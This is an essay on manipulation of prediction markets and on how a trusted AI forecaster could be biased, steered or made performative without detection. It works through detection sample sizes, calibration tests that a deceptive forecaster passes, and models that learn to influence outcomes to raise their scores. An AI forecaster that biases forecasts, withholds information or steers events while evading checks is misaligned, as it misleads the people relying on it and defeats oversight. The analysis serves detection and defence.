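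This is a problem for Hanson and Oprea's argument, which depends on traders suspecting manipulation. The people who read the price will probably suspect it too, and they may ignore a price that the traders have made accurate. Choo and colleagues suggest restricting who can trade and telling decision-makers about the restrictions, so that they have reason to trust the price. But restrictions could also keep out people who would have corrected a wrong price.

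### Telling a manipulator from someone who knows

Outside a laboratory, nobody can observe a trader's motives. On 15 October 2004, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 within minutes on the TradeSports exchange. The company later confirmed that one investor's large trades had caused the drop. A blogger accused the trader of trying to swing the election to John Kerry, and some people suspected the financier George Soros.

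Rhode and Strumpf found that the price returned to normal within about three minutes after the attack ended. They estimated that the trader would have lost more than 10% of the money by buying the contracts back. It therefore seems unlikely that the trader was trying to profit from news, but the motive is unclear. A trader might also sell quickly to cover a bet placed elsewhere or to test how the market reacts, although there were usually cheaper ways to do either.

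The attack received wide press coverage even though the price recovered quickly. It cost about $20,000 and was covered in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Someone who wants headlines may need to move a price for only a few minutes.

In the last two weeks before Barack Obama beat Mitt Romney in the 2012 presidential election, a single trader supplied about a third of all the money bet on Romney on Intrade, then the best-known exchange for election bets. The trader lost nearly $4 million. The economists David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi, who analysed the trading, thought it looked like manipulation, perhaps to keep Romney's supporters and donors hopeful. But the trader might have expected Romney to win, or might have been protecting other investments against an Obama victory.

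In 2024 a similar pattern appeared on Polymarket, a much larger market that uses cryptocurrency. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump, which temporarily pushed up Trump's odds. Many people suspected manipulation because the price was well above poll-based forecasts. Polymarket investigated and said the trader was acting on personal views of the election.

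The trader, who used the name Théo, later told the *Wall Street Journal* about commissioning private polls. These asked people whom they expected their neighbours to support, in case some Trump voters would not admit their own choice. Théo made tens of millions of dollars when Trump won.

To an observer, the trading before the 2012 and 2024 elections would have looked much the same. In each case, one person was buying huge numbers of a candidate's contracts and holding the price above the level that public evidence seemed to support. Théo also spread the bets over several accounts, which looked suspicious, but an informed trader would do the same to avoid driving up the price. A rule that blocked everyone who traded this way would have kept the information from Théo's polls out of the market.

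The election results also leave it unclear whether the large traders had real knowledge. Suppose an observer thinks a large trader is equally likely to have real knowledge, in which case the candidate has an 80% chance of winning, or to have none, in which case the chance is 50%. The probability that the trader had knowledge rises only to 62% if the candidate wins, and falls to 29% if the candidate loses. Théo's private polls are better evidence that he was informed than his profit is, but nobody else could see them during trading.

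Even a trader's apparent motive can be misleading. Giberson quotes a newspaper columnist who considered whether someone in Hillary Clinton's camp was pushing up the price of contracts on her becoming president, or whether a rival was doing it to make her look like a manipulator. The columnist concluded that manipulation is almost impossible to prove.

In one public case, a political party called on its supporters to inflate its price in a prediction market before the 1999 Berlin state election. They succeeded, but according to Deck and colleagues the effect was short-lived. Secret manipulators may do better, because other traders do not know there is anything to correct.

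### Changing what the market is betting on

In some recent cases, traders instead change the result that determines a contract's payout. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines bets that depend on the price of another asset. It cites press reports from July 2026 about a Stanford study that found signs of manipulation in Polymarket's Bitcoin bets.

Suppose a contract pays a dollar if Bitcoin is above a certain price at noon, and at one minute to noon Bitcoin is slightly below that price. Someone who holds a million of the contracts might overpay for Bitcoin by a total of $200,000 to push its price above that level, and still come out ahead. The paper's model shows that such trading takes money from uninformed users of the prediction market and makes the underlying asset's price less informative.

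In October 2025, people were betting on which words Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, would use on its earnings call. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, mentioned the bets and then read out a list of the words. His motive was clear and the stakes were small, but the episode showed how easily one person can decide the outcome of some contracts.

Other traders can usually correct a manipulated price by betting against the manipulator, but this fails when the manipulator can change the outcome. If a port's owner bets that the port will stay open and then keeps it open until the contract expires, a resident who bet on closure loses money, however good the resident's evidence was. Contracts are safer when no trader can easily change the outcome, as with a hurricane's path or a national election. A trader can much more easily change whether a speech includes a certain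 word or what a price is at a particular minute.

### Correcting a trader whom everyone trusts

When a manipulator changes only the price, other traders can correct it, but they have to believe it is wrong. In the port market, the residents do not know whether the seller who moved the price from 94% to 60% was the shipping company or someone with real information. Suppose they think the right price is 60% if the seller is informed and 94% otherwise. The table shows how far they would move the price back and how much they would expect to earn, with *b* still at 100 dollars.

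| Probability that the seller is informed | Price after correction | Expected profit from correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | $31 |
| 50% | 77% | $6.50 |
| 90% | 63% | $0.24 |
| 99% | 60% | less than 1 cent |

The reward that residents expect for correcting a price falls much faster than their doubts about the seller. If they are 90% sure that the seller knows more than they do, the expected reward has fallen by more than 99%. Anyone who restores the right price would still be paid $31, but people who trust the seller do not expect to receive it.

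The experiments tested anonymous trades, or manipulators whom people already suspected. None included a trader with a public record of being nearly always right. Traders probably doubted the trades in these experiments more than they would doubt trades from an account that everyone knew belonged to the world's best forecaster.

With enough money, such an AI could protect the market from other traders by buying as soon as the shipping company sold. Residents could also compare the price with its published forecast, as people could with Metaculus forecasts for some Manifold markets. But if the AI itself moved the price to 60%, by mistake or because its owner had biased it, few people would bet against it. They would need evidence strong enough to outweigh its record, and most would have no reason to look for any.

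## How far a trusted AI forecaster could be biased without being caught

Suppose the company that runs the town's AI forecaster also owns a share of the port. The AI's forecasts are excellent on almost every subject, but its forecasts of port closures are 5 percentage points too low. The company may be steering, which means shifting a trusted forecast on chosen questions to change people's beliefs or decisions. Or the bias may be unintended, and the AI may have learned too much from shipping companies' press releases. The amount of evidence an outside checker would need to detect the bias is easy to calculate.

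A 5-point shift matters most when many people are close to the point where they would choose differently. Suppose each of 1,000 importers can send a container through another harbour for an extra $1,000, or leave it where it is and lose $2,000 if the port closes. Rerouting is cheaper on average if the chance of closure is above 50%. The true chance is 52%, but the AI publishes 47%, so the importers who trust it stay. If all 1,000 do, the port keeps their business, and each importer's expected cost is $1,040 instead of $1,000, a difference few would ever notice.

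The bias hardly affects the AI's record either. On a question with a true probability of 50%, a 5-point error adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. If one in twenty of the AI's questions is about the port, its average score gets worse by 0.000125. By comparison, ten days of extra news improved the Brier score of market prices on ForecastBench by about 0.007.

### How many outcomes a checker needs

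The checker can compare the forecasts with what happened. Suppose the true chance of closure is 50% on every port question and the AI's forecast is 45%. If a closure counts as 1 and no closure as 0, outcomes exceed the forecasts by 0.05 on average, but the gap on any one question differs from that average by 0.5. Over *n* questions, the average gap has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*.

Suppose the checker accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest forecaster and wants an 80% chance of catching a biased one. The expected gap must then be at least 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors, which requires

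*n* = [(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.5/0.05]² ≈ 620.

A checker who already suspects the port forecasts of bias needs 620 resolved port questions to confirm the bias. The Federal Reserve decides on interest rates eight times a year, so collecting 620 questions about its decisions would take 77 years, even if every decision were close to a coin toss.

If the checker knows that one question in twenty may be biased but not which ones, a bias of 0.05 on those questions produces an average gap of only 0.0025 over all questions. That is 20 times smaller, so the checker needs 400 times as many questions, about 247,000. Even then, finding the gap would be weak evidence of deliberate bias, because an honest forecaster could easily be off by a quarter of a percentage point on average. If the owner shifted some forecasts up and others down, the average gap might be zero.

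Sorting the questions by subject makes a bias confined to one subject much easier to detect. Suppose there are 20 equally common subjects and the AI is biased on one of them. The checker has to test all 20, so they need stronger evidence on each to keep the overall risk of a false accusation at about 5%. That takes about 1,330 questions per subject, or 26,600 in total. This works only if the checker's subjects match the bias. If the AI is biased about port closures, for example, the relevant questions might be spread across "transport", "labour disputes" and "trade".

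Bias is easier to detect on questions where the answer is nearly certain. If the true chance of an event is 98% and the forecast is 93%, about 115 resolved questions are enough to detect the bias. As an AI gets better at forecasting, more of its questions may have nearly certain answers.

### What a second forecaster adds

Bias is hard to detect mostly because of luck in the outcomes, which a checker can avoid by comparing two forecasts of the same event. Suppose a second AI is about as skilled as the first and works independently, and their forecasts typically differ by 10 points in either direction. The 0.5 in the formula then becomes 0.1, and the checker needs only 1/25 as many questions.

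| What the checker knows about a 5-point bias | Questions needed, using outcomes | Questions needed, using a second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions it affects | 620 | 25 |
| It affects one of 20 subjects | 26,600 | 1,065 |
| It affects one question in 20 | 247,000 | 9,900 |

The checker also doesn't have to wait for any of these questions to resolve. But if the two forecasters disagree about the port, the second AI may be the one that is wrong.

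Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, proposed a test for forecasters who disagree. Suppose the checker collects all the occasions when one forecaster gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and the other gives 30%. Unemployment cannot rise on both 40% and 30% of those occasions, so if there are enough of them, at least one forecaster must fail. They proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass this test whatever the others do, and that someone without that knowledge will fail it for "most" possible processes, in a technical sense. When the forecasts differ by 5 points near 50%, the checker still needs about 620 resolved questions, but now knows to collect the ones on which the forecasters disagree.

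The check fails if the second AI copies the first, because the gap between their forecasts is then zero however large the bias is. If the second AI copies only partly, giving the first one's forecast 80% of the weight, a 5-point bias leaves a gap of 1 point. Ordinary disagreements shrink in the same proportion, so a checker with exact figures could still find the bias, but rounding to whole percentages might hide it.

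Two AIs can also share a bias without copying each other, since models from different developers tend to make some of the same mistakes. Forecasts of AI progress may be an example. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so within months. One such surprise would be weak evidence of a general problem, and some experts deny that there is one, but Alexander points to many similar misses. Comparing these forecasters would not have revealed the error.

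### Why calibration is weak evidence of honesty

People may trust the AI because its forecasts are well calibrated, but a forecaster who knows nothing can also be well calibrated. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who makes some choices at random can become calibrated on any sequence of events.

The randomness is essential. If an opponent controlled the weather and could predict every forecast, they could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecaster would always be badly wrong. A forecaster who randomises can prevent this using only a tally of how often it has rained after each forecast. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days with a 40% forecast, and on fewer than 50% of the days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster then chooses randomly between 40% and 50%. Rain would worsen the 40% tally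 and improve the 50% tally, and a dry day would do the reverse. If the forecaster chooses each forecast with the right probability, the two effects nearly cancel, so the errors stay small relative to the number of days.

Many other tests have the same weakness. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) explain in *A nonmanipulable test* that a forecaster without knowledge can pass any test that uses only the published forecasts and the outcomes. Their test avoids this, but the forecaster has to provide a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every possible future history. Human forecasters could not do that. A checker with a fixed copy of an AI could at least question it about many imagined histories, though far fewer than the test requires.

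*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payments depend on what happens, designed so that informed forecasters accept it and charlatans refuse. The contract screens for knowledge, but it may not prevent bias. The port's owner has a knowledgeable AI and might pay a penalty for a biased forecast to keep 1,000 customers.

Despite these results, a dominant forecaster's record is good evidence of skill. A forecaster who only balanced tallies would have a poor Brier score compared with rivals who had relevant knowledge. It is harder to tell whether a skilled forecaster can use its knowledge selectively and remain calibrated.

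*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows that a forecaster can publish probabilities it knows are wrong and still be perfectly calibrated. In one example, a financial platform knows each day that the chance of a good market is either 5% or 95%. It wants a reputation for precise forecasts, but its users spend more time on the site when they are unsure. Depending on how much it values each benefit, its best policy can be to publish only 15% and 85%. On one in nine of the days when the true chance is 95%, it publishes 15%. The forecasts are still calibrated because, out of every nine days when it publishes 15%, the true chance is 5% on eight and 95% on one, which averages 15%.

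The same thing could happen at the port. Suppose the true risk of closure is 20% in half of weeks and 60% in the other half, and the AI can distinguish them. The importers would reroute in the dangerous weeks if the AI published the true risk, but they never reroute if it publishes 40% every week. The port closes in 40% of weeks overall, so the AI passes the calibration test no matter how many weeks are checked.

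Jain and Perchet also prove that, in the long run, a calibrated forecaster can make its forecasts less informative than they could be, but can't make them too low on average. A calibration test will therefore eventually detect a constant 5-point bias, but will never detect that information is being withheld.

Blurring worsens the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.24 in the port example, but a checker who sees 0.24 may conclude that closures are hard to predict. A second AI that publishes 20% and 60% would show that they can be predicted better. The checker could look at the weeks when the second AI forecast 60% and the first forecast 40%. About 38 such weeks should be enough to show that the port closes more than 40% of the time in them, and collecting them would take about a year and a half.

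### Questions without a score

All of these tests need outcomes, and some important questions take decades to resolve. If an AI forecasts how many ships will use the port in 2050, nobody can score the forecast until then. By then, the town may have built or abandoned a new terminal because of it.

A conditional forecast, such as the chance of closure if the union strikes, can be scored only when the condition comes true. If that happens one time in ten, the checker needs about 6,200 questions to get 620 outcomes. AI systems may also be worse at these questions for innocent reasons. Alexander says that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is working on a new comparison.

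Causal questions never resolve. Alexander's example is whether electing Democrats harms the economy. A conditional forecast may link a Democratic victory in 2026 with a weak economy in 2027 only because an already weak economy would help the Democrats win. To answer the causal question, someone would have to observe the same country under both election results.

The institute responds by testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game similar to *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to measure the effect of that change. These tests could show whether an AI is generally good at causal forecasts, but they wouldn't reveal a bias in its forecasts about one real port. To find such a bias, a checker would have to compare the AI's forecasts with those of other forecasters and examine its reasoning.

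Governments may want causal forecasts most, because they have to choose between policies. An owner who wanted to influence a decision would therefore have the most to gain from biasing these forecasts, which can't be checked against outcomes.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Some forecasts affect the events they are about, which can leave a forecaster with several accurate answers to choose from. Forecasting of this kind is called performative prediction, a term that *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) credits to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

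Suppose everyone in a town reads the AI's forecast of whether a local bank will fail this year. If the forecast is 20%, most depositors leave their money in, and the bank has a 20% chance of failing because of bad loans. If the forecast is 95%, depositors rush to withdraw, and the bank has a 95% chance of failing. Both forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each is accurate once people have reacted to it.

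A forecaster who publishes 20% can expect a Brier score of 0.16, while one who publishes 95% can expect 0.0475, which is better. An AI trained to get the best score could therefore learn to publish the forecast that ruins the bank, even if its owner doesn't want it to.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The expected Brier score is the same at 10% and 90%, so an owner who preferred one of them could choose it without losing accuracy.

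They also show that the forecast with the best expected score is usually not self-consistent, because exaggerating a little can raise the expected score by making the outcome more predictable. Errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common in their simulations. For yes-or-no questions, a suitable scoring rule can make these errors arbitrarily small, but it may still give one self-consistent forecast a higher expected score than another. No scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small when there are three or more possible outcomes.

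Calibration tests would not catch this bias. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an AI can efficiently learn forecasts that influence events and still pass demanding calibration tests. To an observer, the AI would look like "just a great predictor", yet its forecasts may be useless. Suppose that forecasting a 50% chance of failure for every bank worries depositors just enough that half the banks fail, while forecasting 0% would have kept them all open. The 50% forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help anyone tell which banks will fail.

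Even the second forecaster may not help. Once the 95% forecast is public, an independent AI that sees the queue outside the bank will also forecast 95%, and it will be right. The checker would need a forecast that the second AI made before the first forecast was published. With many similar banks, the checker could instead withhold the forecasts for a random half and compare how many banks fail in each half.

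### Removing the reward for steering

One remedy is to change what the training rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss methods that treat the probability of the outcome as fixed while adjusting the forecast to match it, so the AI gains nothing from changing the outcome. Repeating the adjustment can lead to a self-consistent forecast. In their bank example, a forecast that starts at 50% moves to 47.6% and eventually settles at 10%, while one that starts at 70% moves to 71.8% and settles at 90%. The AI no longer has a reason to prefer either result, but whoever sets the starting point can still choose which result the town gets.

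Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take, but a false forecast can then earn the AI a better expected score than a true one. Hudson describes an example by Othman and Sandholm that can be applied to a town council trying to keep the port open. Mediation would succeed 50% of the time and a public appeal 25%. If the AI reports both figures truthfully, the council chooses mediation, and the AI's expected score is −0.69 under a logarithmic rule where higher is better. If the AI instead gives mediation a 20% chance and reports the appeal truthfully, the council chooses the appeal. The AI's expected score is then −0.56, because an appeal that usually fails is easier to predict. Nobody finds out that the 20% was false, because the council never tries mediation.

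Hudson's solution is to have two forecasters compete, each receiving its own score minus the other's. Suppose the first still gives mediation 20%, but the second gives it 50%. If the council acts on the more favourable forecast for each option, it chooses mediation. The first forecaster then scores −0.92 on average and the second scores −0.69, so the first loses about 0.22 overall. Steering the council towards the appeal would not have helped the first forecaster either, because an easier question raises both scores equally. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition rewards honest forecasts while letting the council always choose the action it prefers.

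The proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson also tested the idea on small models in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained in the usual way learned to influence the choice of action, and their forecasts became less accurate across all the actions. Competing models did not learn to do this, and competition removed most of this behavior from models that had already learned it.

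The competition removes only the reward that comes from the score. An owner who would make a million dollars from the council's decision could ignore the lost points.

### A planner who never lies

An owner might influence people without publishing anything false. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) adds to the cascade model a planner that chooses how accurate each person's private signal will be, though this choice can lower the planner's payoff. The planner cannot lie, knows no more than the public, and makes its choices openly.

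Suppose the planner wants importers to keep using the port, and the public evidence gives a 65% chance that the port will stay open. Each importer also receives a signal that is normally right 70% of the time. An importer whose signal points to closure lowers their estimate to 44% and reroutes, and everyone else learns from that decision. If the planner reduces the accuracy of the signals to 64%, a signal of closure lowers the estimate only to 51%, so the importer stays. Every importer then stays whatever their signal is, and others learn nothing more about the port from their decisions.

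When public opinion is against the planner, the best policy is sometimes to make signals more accurate instead. If people give the port only a 25% chance of staying open, good news from a signal that is right 70% of the time is too weak to change anyone's decision. The planner may then pay for signals that are right at least 75% of the time, in the hope that one of them will be favourable.

Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played both the planner and people deciding whether to buy a car. When the car was bad and the planner wanted everyone to buy it, the planner reduced the buyers' welfare by 40% to 50% compared with no planner. The language model's choices were similar to the mathematically best ones. No humans took part, and the result applies to cases where the planner's interests conflict with those of the buyers. If the car is good, the same planner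 pushes people towards the right decision.

An AI forecaster could have a similar effect if it did less research on the port than on other subjects. Each forecast might still fairly summarise the evidence the AI had found, so the checker would have to find out how much evidence it had looked for and compare its forecasts with those of a forecaster who had looked harder.

### Reasons for less alarm

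The strongest protection against undetected bias is that no forecaster has a monopoly. Alexander names three companies with specialised AI forecasters and estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. A rival's forecasts can expose a bias even if they are much less accurate than the leader's. If the two sets of forecasts typically differ by 20 points, it takes about 100 port questions to reveal a 5-point bias, far fewer than 620. Readers can use rivals' forecasts as traders used outside estimates in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, where prices recovered faster if another site had a forecast for the same question.

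Rivals may also weaken a forecast's influence on events. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that public probabilities have the most effect when they persist, when people consider them credible and when no other signals compete with them. The paper cites earlier research that found such effects to be mixed and often overstated. After the June 2024 US presidential debate, for example, the price of a Trump victory on Polymarket jumped 11 points, but four hours later it was only 2 points above where it had started. Nechepurenko also gives reason to doubt that people choose the right forecaster to trust, since the most prominent prediction market in the 2024 election was the least accurate of those compared.

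AI forecasters can publish their reasoning, which lets a reader check the sources and notice a missing one. If the port forecast never mentions the postponed strike vote, the reporter can point that out the same day. But a published explanation may leave out whatever actually influenced the forecast. Checking every source also takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Auditors can do more if they have access to the system. They could give it the same invented facts about the town's port and about a similar port in which the owner has no stake, and see whether its answers differ. They wouldn't have to wait for outcomes, and could repeat the test hundreds of times in a day. They could also examine the training data and find out who can change the system. These checks may still miss behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden.

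Finally, people may not believe the forecasts enough for steering to work. Alexander says it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously. That limits both the harm a biased forecaster can do and the good an honest one can do. People may trust the forecasts more as AI forecasters build up longer records. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) finds the prospect of very accurate forecasts from systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies "not wholly reassuring", partly because predictions are often attempts to shape the future.

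Several of these protections become weaker if one AI is clearly better than the rest. Suppose it forecasts a 47% chance that the port will close, and a less accurate rival forecasts 52%. Most people would assume the rival was wrong, and on most subjects they would be right. The rival's owner could show that the gap appears on every port question, but the leader's owner could reply that the better AI knows more about ports. The town would need about 620 outcomes to settle the argument.
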